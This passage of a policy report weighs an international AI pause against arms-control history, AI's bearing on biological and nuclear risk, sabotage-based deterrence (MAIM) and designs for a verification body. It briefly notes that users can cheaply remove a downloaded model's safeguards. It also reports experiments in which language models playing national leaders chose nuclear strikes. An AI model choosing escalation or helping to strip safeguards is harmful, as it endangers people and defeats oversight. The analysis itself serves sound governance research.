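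The end of the Cold War made these reforms easier. Governments also concluded START in 1991 and the CWC soon afterwards, which suggests they were generally willing to accept inspections. North Korea added pressure in 1993 by refusing a special inspection. But the new measures directly addressed the weakness exposed in Iraq, the reliance on declared sites, so the discovery there was a real cause of the reforms, along with the political climate.

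A failure can therefore strengthen a regime even as it destroys trust in one member. Governments concluded from Iraq that they needed better inspections, and they kept the NPT. However, Iraq had just lost a war and had no protector on the Security Council. If inspectors caught the United States or China breaking an AI pause, nobody could impose wider access on them, and the other side might leave the pause.

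### The secret Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the BWC. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other members no right to inspect the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that defectors exposed the programme and concludes that the BWC relied too much on members' own reports.

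Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States had given up its own biological weapons. It had, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, so it gave them no way to check.

This case is a good test of how far distrust spreads from one field to another. By 1990 British and American leaders knew about the Soviet biological programme from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik. They complained privately to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, but continued the nuclear talks, and the United States signed START in July 1991. START allowed American inspectors to count missiles, so it did not depend on believing Soviet promises about laboratories. The Senate approved it in October 1992, after President Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed. By then the Soviet government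 that had lied about it no longer existed, which made the breach easier to overlook.

A breach of a biological agreement therefore need not prevent a nuclear agreement that has its own inspections. It does more damage where governments must rely on trust. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

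### The rejected inspection protocol

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections to the BWC. The case for inspections grew stronger that year when Iraq admitted it had also made biological weapons. The negotiators modelled their draft on the CWC, so it required members to declare relevant facilities and admit inspectors. It also provided for short-notice investigations and a new international organisation.

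The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because so many ordinary laboratories could make weapons. He also thought that inspectors might expose companies' secrets and weaknesses in American defences against biological attack. His government feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment. That December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the BWC review conference had to adjourn for a year.

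The CWC had shown that private companies could operate under international inspection, and the chemical industry had supported it. This precedent did not persuade American drug companies, which worried that an inspector could learn about a valuable microbe from a small sample. Defence officials also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb as part of defensive research. Foreign inspectors could easily have mistaken this work for a weapons programme.

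The wider political climate also mattered. The Bush administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001 and announced that December that it would leave the ABM Treaty. But American officials had disagreed about the BWC protocol under President Clinton too, and other countries, including China and Iran, had contested parts of the draft. A more cooperative American president might have kept the talks going without reaching an agreement.

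Successful AI inspections could answer one of the American objections by showing that inspectors can check a company's claims without learning its secrets. They would do little to answer the objection that biological inspections cannot catch a determined cheat.

### Treaty withdrawals since 2002

Governments have left a series of security agreements over the past 25 years, and some of these departures led directly to others.

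| Year | Departure | Connection with other agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The United States left the ABM Treaty | Russia abandoned START II the next day |
| 2003 | North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT | Its 1994 nuclear deal with the United States had just collapsed |
| 2018 | The United States left the Iran nuclear deal | Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 |
| 2019 | The United States left the INF Treaty | Russia stopped observing it too, but both extended New START in 2021 |
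| 2020 | The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights | Russia left in 2021 |
| 2023 | Russia left a treaty on conventional forces in Europe and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban | Both followed the breakdown over Ukraine |
| 2025–26 | Five NATO members that border Russia left the ban on landmines | All cited the threat from Russia |

Russia's abandonment of START II is the clearest case of one withdrawal causing another, because Russia had explicitly linked the two in advance. The practical loss was small, since START II had never come into force and the US and Russian presidents had signed a different treaty on warheads three weeks earlier. The landmine withdrawals are better evidence that shared conditions can lead several countries to leave a treaty, because each of the five countries feared an invasion and would probably have considered leaving whatever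 its neighbours did.

Withdrawal affects whether others expect a government to stay in its next agreement, even though it is usually legal and does not show that the government cheats. In 2019 President Trump also withdrew the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, a step the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, describes as rare. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the next American president would keep an AI pause. If the United States left the pause early, Russia and China would have another reason to doubt American promises about nuclear weapons.

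Even popular bans can lose members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban in 2025, although Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the ban damages the reputation of governments that use these weapons.

### Whether verification standards rise over time

If each treaty made inspections easier to accept, later agreements should have stricter verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), also from the April 2026 research event at Uppsala, scored 31 agreements on verification from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification methods, how much inspectors may see, whether they are independent, whether inspections happen automatically, the provisions for satellites and similar national tools, and how many stages of a weapon's life the methods cover.

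| Agreement | Signed or concluded | Verification score |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | 13.82 |
| BWC | 1972 | 18.82 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | 53.74 |
| START | 1991 | 58.69 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1992 | 36.47 |
| New START | 2010 | 56.84 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | 48.82 |

Miars and colleagues examined whether governments verify more dangerous weapons more strictly. On average they do, by about 14 points, but the BWC is a large exception. The highest scores belong mostly to agreements between Washington and Moscow, which had similar arsenals and similar reasons to demand access. The researchers chose the weights behind these scores, giving the most to the number of methods and the depth of access, and other weights would change the ranking.

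The study does not test whether scores rose over time, but they jumped between the early 1970s and 1987 and have since been roughly level among the American-Russian treaties. A precedent seems to have lasted within that series, where the same two governments inspected similar weapons, but it did not raise the BWC's standard.

Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with what they call verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. These counts may exaggerate the decline, because a successful treaty removes the need for another on the same subject. The CWC remains in force, and states have continued to adopt the Additional Protocol. Still, there is no sign of a steady rise in verified agreements that an AI regime could continue.

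Their explanation is that strong verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". They also say that the most durable systems appeared when rivals had much to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. The second account fits the INF Treaty better, since the two governments would have had little reason to station inspectors outside each other's factories if they had trusted each other. If fear of undetected cheating is what leads rivals to accept strong inspections, an AI pause could have them even while relations were poor.

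### How older treaties affect an AI regime

Older treaties also affect the case for an AI pause. In 1992, supporters of a pause could have pointed to Soviet and American inspectors at missile bases and to a new chemical weapons treaty. As of 2026, the United States has no inspections left with Russia, so supporters have to explain why it should negotiate new ones with China. Andersson Sundén (2025), a physicist who develops verification methods, writes that many people regard nuclear arms control as politically "dead on arrival".

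The lapse also has practical effects. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, stresses that verification requires practical experience as well as expertise. American and Russian inspectors last visited each other's nuclear bases in early 2020. As inspectors retire, an AI body that starts in a few years would find fewer people who have inspected a rival power's military sites.

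Opponents can also use the BWC as a warning. Like biology, AI has many civilian uses, and inspectors may find it hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The objections the United States raised in 2001 would apply almost unchanged to AI companies, which also have trade secrets and military customers. Supporters can reply that AI chips are much easier to count than bacteria. The CWC gives them a better precedent, since its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both the United States and China.

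Some researchers think that trust or a stable balance of power has to come before a treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports an argument that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as a way to preserve that advantage. China might see an AI pause the same way while American companies lead. If so, an AI treaty would benefit more from better nuclear relations than it would contribute to them.

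### Critics who expect China to cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants AI agreements because it intends to break them. According to the paper, American courts would make companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. The paper also argues that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in AI. It cites China's record on trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet and Russian record on arms control.

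The Soviet biological programme and the Russian missile that violated the INF Treaty support part of this argument. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and INF inspections had ended in 2001, years before the first Russian tests that the United States complained about. Baker found no known major failures in the most thorough nuclear verification systems, which is a reason to consider treaties with strong inspections separately. In the German case, other governments knew about the violations and did not act, so better inspections would not have helped.

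Dodge and Hochberg also say it is almost impossible to verify a hostile government's compliance, in a part of the article that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote. They point out that smugglers already evade American export controls on chips. The smuggling also weakens their own proposal that the United States deny China advanced chips, because officials would need to know where the chips are to enforce that too.

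The usual reply is that negotiators design verification for governments that distrust each other. Suppose an official thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that China is honest. Years in which inspectors find nothing would raise that to just 17 per cent if they would catch a cheat half the time, and to 51 per cent if they would catch one nine times out of ten. The official does not need to be confident that China is honest, because good inspections would reveal a breach in time to respond. Daley sets timely warning as the goal for AI, and accepts that no system can prove that nobody is cheating.

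Daley also sees limits to the reply. Verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and a government that expected a permanent advantage from winning the AI race would have little reason to accept inspectors. Opponents can also keep raising the standard of verification they demand. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible but would have been difficult to do secretly, and the two sides disagreed about how much the remaining risk mattered. Critics of an AI pause could raise the same kind of objection about any conceivable hidden data centre.

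*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, proposes starting with smaller promises that each government has its own reasons to keep, such as human control over lethal force and crisis communication lines. It argues that keeping them would build a thin record of cooperation from which deeper agreements could grow. Such promises would be easier to agree on, but keeping them would reveal little about a government's honesty, because a dishonest government would also have reasons to keep them. If an honest government would keep such a promise with probability 0.95 and a dishonest one with probability 0.9, seeing it kept would raise an observer's belief that the government is honest from 50 to only 51 per cent. Communication lines may prevent a war, but they are unlikely to persuade a sceptical government to accept a limit on warheads.

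## How a pause would change the nuclear and biological dangers themselves

If a pause meant that AI gave less new help to people who want biological weapons, governments would have more time to strengthen their defences. But if governments enforced the pause by bombing data centres, they could cause a nuclear crisis.

### Help for makers of biological weapons

AI models can explain laboratory methods and help a beginner work out why an experiment failed. A cap on training would slow or stop improvement in new general-purpose models, so their ability to give this help would grow more slowly.

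The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

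These results do not rule out a large effect. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate. The models tested are also well over a year old. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, cite a safety report from this year which found that several AI companies had restricted their models. The companies could not rule out that the models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but weaker evidence than a trial in which novices succeeded would be.

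Existing models would stay in use under the MIRI draft, and users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with little computing power. The draft's limit of 10^23 operations on further training would not prevent this, since even 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep undeclared, would need about ten weeks to reach it. People may also find better ways to use old models, which Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for.

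Specialised biological tools would remain too. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the draft's ceiling. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took only about 3 × 10^21, so developers could train something similar without approval.

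Skilled biologists probably gain more from such tools than novices do. But the BWC mainly deals with governments, and a government with its own weapons scientists has little need for a chatbot's advice. A pause would therefore do more to help police and DNA suppliers stop amateurs than to help diplomats in Geneva deal with a state programme. It would also give governments time to extend DNA screening and set up the BWC's science mechanism, but would not ensure that they did either.

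### Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems

Herzog and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Attackers might use a model like this against the networks that warn of incoming missiles and carry launch orders. If commanders lost contact with their forces, they might think that a nuclear attack had begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

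Governments usually keep nuclear command networks separate from the internet, which makes attacks harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB drive.

A pause would help defenders if it stopped stronger hacking models from appearing every few months. Defenders could use existing models to find and fix flaws in their own software. But attackers would have many of the same models, and armed forces are slow to replace old software.

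Armed forces could also keep adding existing AI to their command systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that a Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders through AI-supported networks includes nuclear command and communications. It also describes experiments in which language models acting as national leaders occasionally chose nuclear strikes. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that commanders under pressure may trust a computer's list of options and miss a peaceful one it left out. He proposes automatic barriers in command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Such barriers would address the problem more directly than a limit on training.

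AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The article identifies a greater danger in manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which could cut the time for deciding how to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The guidance software for these weapons is specialised, so a cap on large general-purpose models would probably not stop countries from building them.

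### Fear of losing the nuclear deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after being attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways in which superintelligence might remove the ability to retaliate. It could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

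*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. The value of success would have to exceed

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage to the attacker if this fails, and I is the cost of attacking. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 910. If AI raises that chance to 50 per cent, a prize worth 102 is enough. A country that feared such a change might build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner.

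Experts disagree about whether AI could do this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had designed them. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough quickly. AI might even make some nuclear forces easier to protect. But even mistaken fears can cause a war, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that these fears could grow as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible. Rivals might then be tempted to attack before they fell too far behind.

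A verified pause could reduce this fear whether or not it was justified. Governments find it hard to compare their AI systems because they cannot count software the way they count missiles. Inspectors could at least confirm that a rival was not training a much more powerful model. China might then see less need for extra missiles as insurance against an American breakthrough. The effect on arms talks would probably be modest. China began expanding its arsenal before most governments were seriously concerned about superintelligence, and it also worries about American missile defences.

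### How the MIRI draft would use force

The MIRI draft lets any member take "protective actions" against a state or company that is trying to build superintelligence in breach of its rules. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and attacking AI hardware. The member must have credible evidence, and except in an emergency it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to annex territory or change a government.

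Under the draft, the Executive Council reviews each attack but does not have to approve it beforehand. As with challenge inspections, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Members also promise not to retaliate against justified attacks. This promise would not bind a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, and a member whose data centre had just been bombed might ignore it.

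Scher and colleagues spell out these powers because they think a clear threat will deter cheating better. They also point out that governments could disable chips more easily if the chips were concentrated in declared facilities. Their draft also allows the council to use a less violent method, switching chips off remotely, once engineers have built chips that support this securely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

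Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary pause "more an aspiration than a viable plan". They argue that armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They propose relying instead on threats of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

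MAIM does not need a treaty. Its proponents describe a series of escalating actions, each of which would carry its own risk if the target had nuclear weapons.

| Action | Example | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI company's internal messages | The target finds the spies and suspects preparations for an attack |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model or making chips fail more often | The target blames the wrong country |
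| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | The power failure also affects a military base |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre | The target cannot tell whether the missiles carry nuclear warheads |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres or threatening other assets | The target fears that its nuclear forces are next |

Supporters reply that governments would make such threats anyway. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. The original proposal would reduce the danger by making the escalation ladder clear in advance, improving cyberattacks so that missiles would probably not be needed, and building data centres far from cities. Governments could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them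 avoid attacking ordinary commercial services.

Critics question whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack crosses a clear line, whereas AI projects become dangerous gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that MAIM also assumes rivals can see a project reach a dangerous level and stop it in time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the main governments would already have to believe in MAIM. If one side saw sabotage as an accepted warning and the other saw it as an act of war, the threat of sabotage could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

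A pause treaty would draw a clearer line than MAIM does. The MIRI draft, for example, sets a ceiling of 10^24 operations. But dozens of existing models exceed that ceiling, so crossing it would not by itself show that a catastrophe was near. At the speeds the draft assumes, even a site with 100,000 H100s would need almost four months for a run a thousand times larger than the ceiling. If spies found the site early, diplomats could use those months, although better algorithms might shorten that time.

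### When the target has nuclear weapons

Suppose Russia stays outside a pause treaty and American intelligence finds a large cluster of smuggled chips there. Russia refuses to admit inspectors, and American hackers secretly damage the cluster. Russian engineers discover the sabotage, and their government moves the work to a military site and threatens to respond in kind. American leaders must then choose between letting the project continue and attacking a base in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. If they attack, Russian commanders may see missiles on their radar and have only minutes to judge what they are.

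Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think leaders would stop before this point. Officials may still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States seems likely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and it might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

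At least one nuclear-armed state has had its weapons work sabotaged. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, along with operations against Nazi Germany and Iran. The North Korean case did not lead to war, but the programme survived. Kimball says India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. India denied striking a suspected nuclear storage site, and the fighting ended after four days. Such attacks need not end in nuclear war, but there are too few cases to estimate the odds that one would.

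Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that both MAIM and an AI race would increase the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which would increase it more. The same difficulty applies to a pause that governments enforce by attacking data centres. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause lowered the yearly chance of nuclear war by 0.2 percentage points because governments worried less about a rival's AI. If each enforcement crisis had a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, one crisis every ten years would cancel the benefit. With one every twenty years, half the benefit would remain. Nobody knows the real figures, but whether such a pause reduced the risk of nuclear war would depend partly on how often governments needed to use force.

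### The strikes on Iran

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent for protective actions. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work. Iran is the closest recent case, although it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. It hit enrichment and conversion facilities at Natanz and Isfahan and a reactor under construction near Arak, and killed several nuclear scientists. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with aircraft and missiles on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

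The bombing seriously damaged Iran's enrichment programme, which the Pentagon estimated in July had been set back by up to two years. But the IAEA lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left the country in early July.

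Inspectors later visited some undamaged sites, but by the end of 2025 they had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants. A September agreement in Cairo to restore access broke down after European governments brought back UN sanctions. The 2025 strikes evidently did not settle the dispute, and in 2026 the United States and Israel fought a much larger war against Iran. AI Frontiers reports that American forces alone struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and says the war may have been partly about nuclear weapons.

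Governments disagreed about what the attacks meant for the NPT. The American and Israeli governments said they had stopped Iran from getting a bomb, which would also have damaged the treaty. Russia said the strikes had hurt the credibility of the NPT and of IAEA inspections, and China condemned attacks on facilities under safeguards. In September 2025, Iran and several other countries proposed an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear sites, but withdrew it after American lobbying. Iranian politicians had threatened to leave the treaty, but Iran was still a member in May 2026, when its quarrel with the United States dominated the review conference.

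Something similar had happened in Iraq, where UN weapons inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country for obstructing them. Inspections did not resume until November 2002. Scher and colleagues cite this bombing as another precedent. It destroyed some military sites but left other governments with much less information about Iraq's weapons in the years before the 2003 invasion.

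An attack on data centres could create the same problem. It would destroy chips, but copies of a dangerous model might survive on a few hard drives, and the inspectors who could look for them might have to leave. Other countries might hide their chips if they thought declaring them would give an attacker a list of targets. The same fear could weaken nuclear inspections, because a government that had seen both Iran's enrichment plants and a rival's data centres bombed would have another reason to refuse the IAEA extra information.

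Force would do less harm to the IAEA if governments used it only against sites that had already refused inspectors. Even then, the AI body would need to keep its inspectors clearly separate from military planning. This would be difficult under the MIRI draft, which gives the United States and China all the information the technical body collects.

### Benefits that a pause would forgo

More capable AI might also help the institutions that control nuclear and biological risks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that human-level AI could help monitor arms control agreements. It might combine satellite images, trade records and scientific papers to find a hidden enrichment plant, which IAEA inspectors struggle to do today. But a system that could find a hidden plant might also find mobile missile launchers, so a pause that delayed it would protect deterrence but also delay an improvement in safeguards.

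A pause would not have to delay simpler improvements. The IAEA could use models small enough to train without approval to sort camera footage and look for changes in satellite images. Health agencies could keep using existing models to search news and hospital reports in many languages for signs of an outbreak. On 31 December 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot detected the outbreak in Wuhan with software far less capable than today's models. In many countries, disease surveillance needs more laboratories and faster reporting as much as it needs better AI.

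The loss for vaccines is harder to estimate. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise an mRNA vaccine until December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took most of that time, so faster design alone would have saved little. Better AI could still help with diseases such as HIV, for which decades of research have not produced an effective vaccine.

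The draft encourages research on medical diagnosis and drug discovery as long as it does not advance general-purpose AI. The technical body may also authorise training runs above the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations for medical technology and other uses that its director-general considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them. A successor to Evo 2 or a large model for checking biological laboratories could therefore go ahead under supervision. The body would need biologists to judge such requests, since a model that helped researchers design a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

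## How the design of the AI body changes the effects

Governments could place an AI body inside an existing agency or keep it well separate from existing agencies. Their choice would affect which budgets it draws on and which other institutions would be harmed if it failed. A body verifying a training limit like the one in the MIRI draft could take four main forms.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who supplies inspectors | Whose consent it needs | Likely effect of failure elsewhere |
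|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the IAEA | All IAEA members | The IAEA, partly from its own staff | Two-thirds of IAEA members | Less trust in nuclear inspectors |
| New stand-alone agency | Members of the new treaty | Open recruitment, including from the IAEA and OPCW | Every state whose ratification the treaty requires | Little legal effect, but more doubt about new treaties |
| US-China mutual inspection | The two governments | The two governments | Both governments | Damage to US-China nuclear talks |
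| One agency for several technologies | All members, through one budget | A shared pool | Members of every treaty it takes over | Nuclear, biological and AI inspections all at risk |

### How each arrangement would work

An AI division of the IAEA would start with laboratories, training courses and a payroll. The agency could decide how many nuclear inspectors to reassign and when, as it did for the Iran deal. But its statute covers only atomic energy, so members would probably have to amend it. That takes a two-thirds vote at the general conference and ratification by two-thirds of the members, or about 120 countries. In 1999, members approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. The OPCW would be no easier to adapt, because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the CWC.

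The United States and China might also object to the IAEA's board, which has 35 members and decides most questions by majority. Governments could get some of the savings without a merger. The IAEA and the CTBTO are separate organisations but share a complex in Vienna and services such as security and medical care.

A new agency would need its own treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, but the nuclear test ban requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list, and some still haven't ratified. An AI pause could hardly start without the United States and China, but every other country named in such a list would also be able to block the treaty. The CWC took more than four years to come into force after the first signatures, and its preparatory commission used part of that time to train inspectors, which a preparatory body for an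 AI agency could also do.

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC, which they created in 1991. The two governments share the cost equally, and most inspectors keep their ordinary jobs between missions. The IAEA inspects the plants as well. A US-China version of this arrangement would take little from the IAEA's budget or staff. However, Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons and were already on better terms when they began. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

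Mutual inspection would also give other countries little assurance. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, notes that British and American government institutes already test frontier models and asks why the other 191 states should go without the same protection. He wants the UN to have technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, which no multilateral body can do now.

No single agency inspects several catastrophic technologies worldwide. The closest precedent is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles after 1991 while the IAEA handled nuclear work. UNSCOM relied heavily on staff lent by governments. In early 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on Iraq. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, but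 the IAEA kept its nuclear role. If one agency had run every inspection, the scandal could have damaged nuclear safeguards far beyond Iraq.

UNMOVIC employed its own staff and kept a list of more than 300 trained experts it could call up. In 2006 a commission led by Hans Blix, who had run UNMOVIC, proposed keeping a small permanent unit with this expertise. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC the following year.

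### The dispute over central and fragmented governance

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the same choice for AI policy in general. It defines centralisation as placing an issue under a single umbrella body's authority, and treats it as a matter of degree. The main alternative is a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. The IAEA, the OPCW, the BWC and the WHO already form a loose regime complex, which a separate AI body would join.

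A central body needs fewer secretariats and meetings, which helps small delegations most. It can also stop one treaty from undermining another. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons even though they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments only agreed to phase them down in 2016. An independent AI body could make a similar mistake, for example by refusing to let the IAEA train a model for analysing satellite images.

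On the other hand, large institutions are slow to create. Cihon and colleagues point to trade talks, where 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, but 125 parties took 91 months in the round that began in 1986. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its public failure could discredit better proposals that came later. Separate institutions would all have to fail at once to do the same damage.

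Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear, biological and AI inspections each have a 20 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. If separate bodies run them and fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If one body runs all three and has the same 20 per cent chance, both chances are 20 per cent. Governments lose an average of 0.6 inspection systems either way. A merger reduces the average loss only if pooled money and skills make the single body less likely to fail than each separate body.

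Separate bodies may still fail for the same reason. The IAEA and OPCW both refer serious breaches to the Security Council, and BWC members can bring complaints to it. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response in any of these cases. An AI agency that relied on the council would face the same veto, even if it had its own treaty and headquarters. The MIRI draft avoids the veto by letting members act on their own.

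Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be worthwhile if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that a poorly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because governments would be stuck with it. They also warn that creating one could use up scarce political attention and move discussions away from more experienced institutions. The need for a coherent set of issues weighs against combining AI with biology, since chip inspectors and microbiologists share few skills. The case for combining AI and nuclear inspections is stronger but limited mainly to accounting, seals and sampling.

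### The case for and against an "IAEA for AI"

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want a new agency modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that this agency set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to develop out of the national institutes that test AI models. The institutes would first compare results and methods, then agree on standards through international summits, monitor companies and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

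Belfield argues that AI hardware is in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology. Each type of equipment on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He also notes that the IAEA began modestly, with safeguards for research reactors and small power reactors.

His agency would promote frontier AI as well as make it safer, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. A pause body would have to stop some of the work that his agency would encourage, so people who support an IAEA for AI may not support a pause. Other proposals are narrower. In October 2026, around 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced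 AI* (Report, 2026). A register would need far fewer inspectors than a pause.

Critics doubt that methods designed for uranium can work for software. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, stresses that people can copy and adapt AI models. According to the analysis, comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes nuclear control look more successful than it has been. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

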